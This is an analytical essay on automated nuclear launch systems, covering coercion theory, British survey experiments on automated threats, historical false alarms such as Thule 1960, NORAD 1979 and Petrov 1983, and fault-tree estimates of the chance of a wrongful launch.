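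Thomas Schelling, an American economist, proposed a way round the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A state can take steps, such as putting its forces on high alert, that create a risk of war it does not fully control, instead of threatening to start a nuclear war deliberately. The other side must then decide whether the dispute is worth that risk. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

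In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automated launch is closer to throwing away the wheel than high alert or pre-delegation is, because both of those still leave a person to make a suicidal choice. The consequences affect what software does only if somebody programs it to account for them.

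Let C be the target's loss if it gives way to the threat, and W its loss from a nuclear attack. Let d be the chance of a launch if the target defies the threat, and y the chance if it gives way. A target that minimizes its expected loss gives way if (d − y) × W is greater than C. If W is 50 times C, for example, the target gives way only if defiance raises the chance of a launch by more than two percentage points.

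The pressure on the target depends on the difference between d and y. Automation may raise d by removing the leader's chance to reconsider, but it also raises y, because a false alarm can set off the software even if the target has complied. Such errors weaken the threat, since a target that expects to be hit anyway gains less by complying. An accident-prone system puts more pressure on the target only if complying reduces the danger of an accident, perhaps because the threatening state then switches the system off.

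### The Estonia experiments

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

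In the non-automated version, Putin makes the final decision. In the automated version, a computer makes that decision, and Russian AI launches a weapon if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

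Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for crossing it on a seven-point scale, which measures the threat's effectiveness.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the survey three times. In the first study, each person read one version. The second did the same but left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer makes the final decision, since a real system might well include an override. The third used the second study's wording with Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

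| Sample | Perceived chance of a launch if NATO crosses the line, automated against non-automated | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.05) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
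| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both) | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) | No significant difference |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if automation had no effect. Schwartz and Horowitz give p-values in their text rather than confidence intervals, but rough 95 per cent intervals follow from them if the tests were two-sided. The 12.3 points could be anything from about 5 to 20 at the widest, and the MPs' 9 points anything from about 1 to 17. Nine per cent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. (In their August article Schwartz and Horowitz put the public's increase at over 13 points and mention more than 1,000 citizens, so that figure may come from the second study.)

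In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and British nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected a backlash on all three, and suggest that opinions were already too strong to change much more.

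In theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and people give way because they believe it. The researchers describe their evidence for this as "somewhat inconsistent". Only the first study, which used the starkest wording, found both effects. In the second, participants found the threat more believable but were not clearly more likely to give way. The MPs gave way more often but did not find the threat more believable.

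Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but they differ from the steering-wheel argument.

A further problem is that, in the first study, automation raised the public's perceived chance of a launch by about as much whether NATO crossed the line or not. In the notation above, d and y rose together, so giving way reduced the perceived risk by no more than before. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might push a target to back down. That could happen only if people expected the danger to end once NATO gave way, and the published wording of the threat is unclear on whether it would.

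Answering a survey is also very different from making a decision in a crisis. Respondents had no allies to consult and no new intelligence, and nobody would die because of their answers. MPs are closer to power than the public, but the prime minister and the cabinet would make the decision, and most MPs are not nuclear specialists. The experiments support only the claim that some people say they would be more cautious when facing a threat they know is automated.

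### Known, believed and irreversible

A commitment can deter only people who know about it. The Soviet Union never announced its Perimeter system, so although the system may have reassured Soviet leaders, it could hardly frighten a Western public that had never heard of it.

A state that announces an automated launch system still has to convince others that it exists. It is unlikely to let them inspect the software, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, a state also has a reason to claim a system it has not built. Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario avoids this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat. In their August article, they list what could make a real claim more believable, including intercepted communications, a public announcement that puts the leader's reputation at stake, desperation on the battlefield, and an autocrat's known distrust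 of his own officers. They add that even a moderate chance that the system exists might make a target hesitate.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives reasons to doubt any state that claims to have automated launch. It argues that political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions, though published requests are weak evidence about secret nuclear work. Perimeter supports the argument only in part, because Soviet leaders apparently refused a fully automatic trigger but accepted a system that could pass the decision to a few duty officers. Still, if the general argument is convincing, a state can expect less leverage from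 saying that it has automated launch.

A demonstration could show that the software is able to launch a missile, but not that the leader has no hidden way to stop it. The threat depends on the lack of an override. If the leader can still cancel the launch, the target has reason to think he will, and the threat is little more credible than an ordinary one. But without an override, nobody can cancel a launch triggered by a faulty sensor. In the Estonia scenario, software would have to distinguish a NATO attack from a patrol flight or an exercise, and Putin could not recheck the evidence.

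A designer can limit this conflict when the aim is retaliation, because an override that works while the leader is alive does not weaken a system meant for use after his death. When the aim is coercion, the same override weakens the threat, so a state has a motive to leave it out, or to keep it and deny that it exists. Keeping a secret override looks more attractive, since the state would get some of the leverage without handing the decision to software, but a rival that believes the bluff may try to disable the system before it can fire.

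## What past false alarms show about automated warning

Warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. These false alarms make good test cases for launch software, which has never had to respond to a real attack. An assessor identifies where in the launch chain the software would be connected, then works out what its rules would have done with the data that reached that point during the false alarm. The assessor also asks what exposed the error, how long that took, and whether the software would have had the same evidence.

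### How often the alarms came

The best public count of false alarms is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). American officers handled warnings in telephone conferences at three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at anything unusual. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

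| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, there were about 12 routine conferences a day and a possible threat every two or three days. Some of the 3,703 routine conferences followed a real physical event that a sensor had picked up and that needed a look, while others followed operators moving or reconfiguring a sensor, so it would be wrong to call them false alarms. Faults inside the computers and communication lines were a separate problem. NORAD spokesmen put these at two or three a year, but NORAD had kept no records of them before June 1980.

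The senators counted four threat assessment conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by GAO, the congressional audit office, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. The senators' figure is probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference.

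### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The US Air Force built a radar at Thule, Greenland, as part of a network meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. On 5 October 1960, soon after the radar began operating, it reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) adds that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty.

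The radar had detected the rising moon. Its pulses travelled about 240,000 miles to the moon and returned after 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away returns in about 0.03 seconds. The designers had apparently not considered that the beams could reach as far as the moon, according to *BMEWS*, a history of the radar. A radar calculates distance from the delay of the echo, so a program that expects only short delays can match a late echo to a more recent pulse and underestimate the distance. This is presumably why the moon appeared to be as close as a missile.

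Time credits the diagnosis to an engineer named Holmes, who got out of bed to hear the signals described by phone. In another often-repeated story, a NORAD officer asked where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. No exact timing seems to be public. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on an official Pentagon history, says only that people quickly realized the report was false.

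Software authorised to launch on this radar's report would have launched. No warning satellites existed yet to contradict the radar, and the software would not have taken Khrushchev's whereabouts into account. Requiring 99 per cent certainty would not have helped, because the percentage was calculated on the assumption that the objects were of a kind the designers had thought of.

### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

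Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and its backup command post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

According to the National Security Archive, the 1979 false alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack. The simulated data passed into the live warning display for reasons that nobody fully explained, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. They were testing on the live system because the Air Force had refused them a separate test computer for lack of funds. This account corrects the popular explanation, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician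 put a training tape into the computer by mistake.

In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers spotted the error. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, both received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing, even though NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. By Brown's account, they judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

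Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. PBS mentions that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning, which may explain why the accounts differ.

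If launch software had relied on NORAD's processed data, it would have launched in response to a large, coherent simulated attack that someone had written to look real. The same software connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received no sign of an attack.

### A chip that wrote twos, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. Some minutes later the display showed land-based missiles too. The Pentagon's screen then showed different numbers, including a count of 220 missiles that had supposedly landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

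The cause lay in a device that put NORAD's warnings into message form. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. An integrated circuit, later priced at 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to others. (Brown later told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected circuit fail again, so the diagnosis is probable rather than certain.)

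SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced all the command posts within minutes that there was no attack: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. SAC still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, though they did not taxi. The Department of Defense explained that month that SAC had to give this order on any missile warning, however unlikely.

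Ending the alarm took 32 minutes and caused some confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, this conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later, NORAD ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The system showed false missiles again, SAC's crews restarted their engines, and a program change meant to catch a repeat of the error failed to do so in time.

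In a famous telephone call at three in the morning, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard that 2,200 missiles were on the way. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, dates the call to November 1979 in his memoirs, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date is probably right, because the hour fits that alarm, whereas the November one began shortly before nine, and the faulty circuit behind the June alarm produced numbers like 2,200.

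Software that read these messages at SAC or the Pentagon would have launched weapons unless it had a rule to reject warnings in which the missile count changed erratically or missiles had supposedly landed without exploding. The same software at NORAD would have had no warning to act on.

### Petrov and the Oko satellites, 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites, which detected missile plumes in infrared, reported one launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge at their control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

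No official Soviet record of the night seems to be public, so the details come from what Petrov and other officers remembered years later. Petrov said that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and that he distrusted a system rushed into service. Ground radars had found nothing, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so at first this was weak evidence of a false alarm. He judged the alarm false within minutes, but told the BBC in 2013 that he became sure only 23 minutes after it, when nothing had happened.

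Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alert, could neither order nor forbid a launch. He gave an assessment to officers who reported to the General Staff and the political leadership, and they could still wait for the radars. The popular version, as told in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), overstates his role by presenting him as all that stopped a Soviet launch. If the arrangement that Hruby and Miller describe already existed in 1983, the alert also went to the leadership automatically, and Petrov could only argue against it.

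His judgement still mattered, because confirming the attack would have given his superiors a much stronger reason to prepare a response before the radar evidence arrived. Nobody knows what they would have done. The World adds that two months later, during a war scare, the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on alert, and that the same warning of five missiles might then have seemed more believable.

A program that launched on satellite data alone would have fired during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed so few missiles. The same reasoning could have stopped the program from launching, but only if a programmer had thought to include it beforehand.

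### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar tracked it correctly, but its path resembled that of a submarine-launched missile from the Norwegian Sea. Such a missile might have been meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. By most accounts, the alarm ended within minutes, when the track showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

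President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated Russia's nuclear command system, according to Kimball. There is little public evidence that he came close to launching, although many who retell the story conclude that he did. The evidence is mainly Yeltsin's own remark, made during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had a motive to look in command. The briefcase he is supposed to have opened connects the president to his commanders, and opening it does not order a strike. Still, this is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state while it lasted.

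Software that treated any missile on such a path as an attack would have launched in response to a scientific experiment.

### Four kinds of cause

Each kind of cause needs a different remedy, and a second kind of sensor would not expose every kind of cause. The table includes two lesser-known alarms from the senators' list of threat assessment conferences.

| Cause | Alarms | Would a second kind of sensor have exposed it? |
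|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Thule, 1960; a falling rocket body, October 1979; Oko, 1983 | Yes, if one was available in time |
| Component fault | The chip, June 1980 | Yes, if read directly |
| Test data entering a live system | NORAD, November 1979 | Yes, unless the test data imitated both sensors |
| Correct reading of an unforeseen event | Soviet training launches, March 1980; the Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No, because there was a real rocket |

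The October 1979 false alarm is another reason not to rely on a computed confidence. A radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon (Odom, 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received the call at four in the morning and wondered how to use his remaining four or five minutes (National Security Archive, 2022, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*).

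In March 1980, by contrast, the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Early in a missile's flight, software can only calculate a fan-shaped area where it might land. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that this area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon for one of the four missiles.

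Neither this alarm nor the Norwegian one came from a software bug. A bug makes a program deviate from its specification. If the specification is to report any missile that might hit North America, failing to report the March 1980 launch would have been a bug. The measurements and calculations were correct, but the system lacked information about why the rocket had been launched, which debugging cannot supply. Engineers could change the specification to ignore small launches from known training areas, but an enemy could then begin an attack from one of those areas. Giving the software notices of planned launches would help only if the notices reached it, and in 1995 Norway's notice did not reach the radar crews.

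Thule is close to the border between the two types. Nothing had broken there either, and the gap was in the design. But the Thule radar reported missiles when there were none, whereas the Russian radar correctly reported a rocket. GAO similarly distinguished the failures of November 1979 and June 1980, which it considered preventable, from other false reports of launches, which it expected because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

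### Replaying the alarms

The table below applies four possible launch rules to the five main alarms, assuming that the software received the same information the officers saw on their screens. The 100-missile limit is only an illustration.

| Alarm | Launch on any warning | Launch only if at least 100 missiles appear | Launch only if satellites and radars, read directly, both report an attack | Launch only after nuclear explosions and loss of contact |
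|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Launch | No launch | No launch (no satellites yet) | No launch |
| NORAD, 1979 | Launch | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Chip, 1980 | Launch | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Oko, 1983 | Launch | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| Norway, 1995 | Launch | No launch | Possible launch | No launch |

A program that combined the 100-missile limit with the two-sensor rule would have passed all five tests. This is weak evidence that the program would be safe, because it is easy to find rules that fit past alarms. Real missiles fired in a very large exercise could satisfy both rules, and so could test data that imitated satellite and radar signals together. The rules could also fail in a real attack, because an enemy could start with fewer than 100 missiles, and waiting for radar takes minutes that the state may think it does not have.

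The last column describes a system like Perimeter. These alarms never tested its explosion sensors, so they don't show how often those sensors are wrong.

Software could have made some of the comparisons that the officers made. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds under most conditions, and a program can follow such an instruction. The officers had an advantage over software because they made the comparison before any written instruction called for it, and noticed other oddities that nobody had told them to look for.

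### Accidents that the system produces

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Small faults in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw, and if the system is also tightly coupled, each step sets off the next before people can intervene. Extra safeguards may make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and added that organisations have reasons not to learn from their near misses.

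The June 1980 false alarms fit the theory well. The false numbers travelled in messages meant to test the lines. A conference called to resolve the alarm helped cause an aircraft to take off, and the search for the fault caused another alarm. Sagan argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the system's design, according to the National Security Archive. He also thought the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. For example, if the Soviet Union had held its March 1980 training launches on the night of 3 June instead, real missiles would have appeared on the sensor displays while false ones were on SAC's screen.

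Others reply that people caught every false alarm. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They thought the system had worked, because its human part corrected the electronic part. An opinion article in Warrior Maven calls the near-miss claims greatly exaggerated, arguing that no alarm ever led to a missile attack conference. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

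The reply is convincing for 1979 and 1980, because officers had independent evidence within minutes and the steps they took were easy to reverse. It is less convincing as a forecast, because the people who caught these alarms were not working during a nuclear crisis. However, false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis were not followed by a launch either, which counts in its favour. Repeated alarms may also change how people respond, and Brown worried that they would lead officers to ignore a real one.

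The reply does not support automated launch, because it credits the outcome to people who doubted what their screens showed. Brown told Carter to keep relying on those "human safeguards". Someone who thinks Perrow and Sagan are too pessimistic about the existing system still has no reason to expect the same results once software can launch by itself.

### A partly secret record

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure mode exists, but adding cases can't prove that the list is complete, and this list has obvious gaps. The public could read one Pentagon memo on the June alarms, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), only in a censored copy until an appeals panel declassified it in January 2025. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alerts. There is no public Soviet, Russian or Chinese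 equivalent of the senators' count.

Official documents can also be wrong. In November 1979, *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told diplomats to inform NATO allies that the American fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert. Brown wanted to be "brutally honest internally" about the June failures while fixing them with little publicity, so his private memos are probably more reliable than the statements to allies and reporters.

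The absence of a launch is also hard to interpret. It would be likely if the risk were tiny, but also quite possible if the risk were substantial and the world had been lucky. Only a calculation with stated assumptions can narrow the range. An assessor with access to a particular system can at least improve the data by asking for the logs of every minor fault and routine conference, including those that officers dismissed in seconds. The false counts of 3 June, for example, had appeared on SAC's screen for six seconds on 28 May, and nobody found the cause before they recurred.

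## Estimating the chance of a wrongful launch

A fault tree, a method that engineers also use for nuclear power stations, makes the assumptions behind a risk estimate explicit. The analyst writes the event to avoid at the top and the failures that could lead to it underneath. If several failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their chances. If any one of several causes would be enough, the analyst adds their rates. For a launch in response to a false alarm, the simplest tree has three factors:

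wrongful launches per year = serious false alarms per year × chance that confirmation fails × chance that nobody stops the launch

A serious false alarm here means one sensor reports an attack that isn't happening. Confirmation fails if the second sensor also appears to show an attack. The last factor equals 1 if software launches the weapons by itself and nobody can veto it.

Unauthorised launches need a separate branch in the model, because a rogue crew or an intruder in the launch software could cause one without a false alarm. Their rate would be added to the figures below.

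### A worked example

This example assumes, for illustration, that a serious false alarm happens once a year, a real attack happens once in 1,000 years, and each sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real equals the rate of real alarms divided by the rate of all alarms. Over 100,000 years, there are 100 real attacks, of which the first sensor detects 99, and 100,000 false alarms. So 99 of the 100,099 alarms are real, or about 0.1 per cent. Almost all the alarms are false, even though the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

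A second, independent sensor that wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 would confirm 100 of the false alarms and 98 of the 99 real ones. A confirmed alarm would then be real about 49 per cent of the time.

That result assumes that the two sensors' errors are unrelated. If a common-cause failure, perhaps a fault in a program that merges their data, makes both sensors register 5 per cent of the false alarms, it adds 5,000 wrong confirmations. The second sensor also confirms 95 of the other 95,000 false alarms by chance. Only 98 of the 5,193 confirmed alarms, or about 2 per cent, are then real.

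If launch were automatic, each of those 5,095 confirmed false alarms would cause a wrongful launch, a rate of about 0.051 a year. At a constant rate r, the chance of at least one wrongful launch in t years is 1 − e^(−rt), or 78 per cent over 30 years. If people stop 99 of every 100 launches, the 30-year chance falls to about 1.5 per cent.

| Confirmation | Chance that the alarm is real | Wrongful launches a year, automatic launch | Chance of at least one in 30 years, automatic launch | The same, if people stop 99 in 100 |
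|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sensor) | 0.1 per cent | 1 | Nearly 100 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Second sensor, unrelated errors | 49 per cent | 0.001 | 3 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| Second sensor, 5 per cent of false alarms fool both | 2 per cent | 0.051 | 78 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

Some published estimates leave out common-cause failure. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes a 1985 calculation by Barbara Marsh of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who used a rate of about one false alarm a year. She assumed that a launch would require false alarms from both satellite and radar within the 27-minute flight of a land-based missile. She calculated that this would happen about once in 20,000 years if the errors were unrelated. If one false alarm in 20 affected both sensors, it would happen about once in 20 years.

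### Which input matters most

Halving any of the three factors halves the rate of wrongful launches, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. In this example, the human factor has the largest effect, changing the rate a hundredfold. The share of false alarms that fool both sensors comes next. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce wrongful launches under automatic launch from 0.051 to 0.011 a year. By contrast, making the second sensor ten times less likely to confirm a false alarm by chance would reduce them by less than 2 per cent, because nearly all wrong confirmations happen when a single cause fools both sensors.

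The share of real attacks that the sensors detect and the frequency of real attacks are both inputs that have no effect on the rate of wrongful launches. A manufacturer's claim of 99.9 per cent detection, even if true, is therefore not evidence that a wrongful launch is any less likely.

The common-cause share is hard to estimate from the historical record. Of the five main alarms in the previous section, only the Norwegian rocket might have triggered both kinds of sensor. One case out of five is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 70 per cent, and these five are famous cases rather than a random sample.

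The human factor also depends on the others more than the formula suggests. In 1979 and 1980, officers stopped the alarms by checking sensor data that contradicted their screens. If a fault causes both sensors to give the same false warning, officers have much less evidence that the alarm is false. If people stopped only half of those alarms, the chance of a wrongful launch in 30 years would be 53 per cent rather than 1.5 per cent. An assessor therefore needs to know how often people catch false alarms when both sensors agree, a rate that may be far lower than the one for false alarms in general.

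### Why a crisis changes the inputs

A crisis can raise all three factors together. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that both the United States and Russia require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but may act on one when tension is high. They cite Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence officers already expected an attack, one faulty sensor could be enough to give NORAD high confidence that it was happening. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a crisis it could treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, which would turn an ordinary breakdown into a serious false alarm.

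In the worked example, such a rule would raise the chance that confirmation fails from about 5 per cent to 100 per cent. If people, frightened and short of time, also stopped only 9 launches in 10, the rate of wrongful launches would rise from about 0.0005 to 0.1 a year. One month of crisis would then carry as much risk as 16 years of calm.

A real attack is also more likely in a crisis, so people have good reason to take alarms more seriously. Suppose the rate of attacks rises a hundredfold, to one every ten years. An alarm that both sensors confirm is then real about 66 per cent of the time, even with the common-cause failure, and refusing to act on it would be much harder to justify. But an alarm from one sensor is still real only about 9 per cent of the time. In this example, political tension is much weaker evidence of an attack than confirmation from a second sensor.

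Leaders may not apply Bayes' rule when they receive a warning of attack. In 1995 the risk analysts Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck applied it to a president in that position. According to Baum, they suggested that after the Cold War a president who did not reason this way might overestimate the chance that the attack was real.

### The Barrett, Baum and Hostetler model

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler made the most detailed public estimate of this risk for the United States and Russia. They define inadvertent nuclear war as a launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack. They use a fault tree to model how an alarm passes through the three levels of American warning conference to the president, and they assume Russia's procedure is roughly equivalent.

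The tree has separate branches for calm and crisis. It includes ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorism that a government mistakes for an attack by the other state. For crises, it also includes missile display conferences that officers cannot resolve before the leader has to decide.

For alarm rates, Barrett and colleagues used American counts from 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year. These counts apparently exclude routine conferences, since they include the figure of 78, which was the senators' 1979 count of possible threats. There were two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, based on the Cuban missile crisis being the only one in 50 years. They assume a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

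They modelled the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes as e^(−w/y), where y is the average number of minutes it takes to check an alarm. Their central value for y is 3.5. If an American president has about 20 minutes after a warning of land-based missiles, only 0.3 per cent of alarms are still unresolved when time runs out. They assume that a Russian leader has practically no time after a warning of missiles from a nearby submarine, so nearly all of those alarms are still unresolved when time runs out.

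The chance that a leader would launch was harder to estimate because no leader has ever done so. Barrett and colleagues used a standard rule for events with no recorded failures. For calm periods, they knew of one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket, from which the rule gives an average chance of one in three. For crises, they knew of none and treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages one in two. These figures reflect a lack of data more than any knowledge of leaders. Assuming that leaders would refuse 99 times in 100 would reduce the calm-period estimate by a factor of about 30.

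They then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain input from its range. The two versions of the model differ on whether a leader could believe a false alarm when relations are calm.

| Yearly chance of inadvertent US-Russian nuclear war | Launch possible in calm and crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
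| 90 per cent range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

If the rate stayed constant for 30 years, the first range would imply a chance of war between about 0.6 and 88 per cent over that period. Four inputs account for most of the spread: the time available to decide, the number of threat assessment conferences, the mix of land-based and submarine missiles in the apparent attacks, and the chance that leaders launch. Uncertainty about nuclear terrorism contributes much less, because Barrett and colleagues expect terrorism to cause serious alarms far less often than ordinary faults do.

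In the first version, about half the risk comes from crises. Under its assumptions, the two countries are in crisis for only about 14 hours a year on average, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

The top of the range is hard to reconcile with history. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of passing the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without such a war would be about 7 per cent. At the mean of 2 per cent a year, it would be nearly 50 per cent, so the absence of a war is only weak evidence against that estimate. Barrett and colleagues think they may have overestimated some inputs, including the frequency of crises, which they based mostly on the Cold War. They also think the total may be too low, because systems can fail in ways the tree does not include.

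When Barrett and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate in their model, the estimated risk fell by less than expected. This result comes from their method, not from the warning systems. They infer the chance that an alarm reaches the president from the number of past alarms that did not, so fewer alarms also mean less evidence that officers stop them. An assessor who used this method could undervalue a real improvement in the sensors.

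### Later estimates and extensions

In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance per year of a crisis like the Cuban one leading to full-scale nuclear war. He separately put the yearly failure rate of deterrence from all causes at about 1 per cent, which is close to the median in the first column above. This agreement supports the model's estimate less than it seems to, because Hellman's figure also includes deliberate wars, and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from him.

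Barrett returned to the subject for RAND in *False Alarms, True Dangers* (2016), using a similar model. One of his recommendations, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), is that the United States should try to make Russia less likely to activate Dead Hand. In fault-tree terms, this would reduce the time during which the system is switched on and could receive a false signal.

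Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extended the tree to cover all nuclear-armed states. Six of its 14 scenarios begin with a deliberate first strike, and eight with a mistaken belief that an attack is under way. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, one that led to nuclear war (the Second World War) and 59 that might have. They declined to calculate a total probability because judging how close each incident came to nuclear war would take "considerable guesswork".

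None of these models estimates how much launch software would add to the risk. Oliver Guest offered a personal guess in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023). He thought that specialised AI made nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 per cent more likely, and attributed about 30 per cent of that increase to states delegating launch authority to AI. Delegation would therefore make nuclear war about 9 per cent more likely. Guest warned that he had not based these numbers on a formal model.

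### Whether such numbers can guide policy

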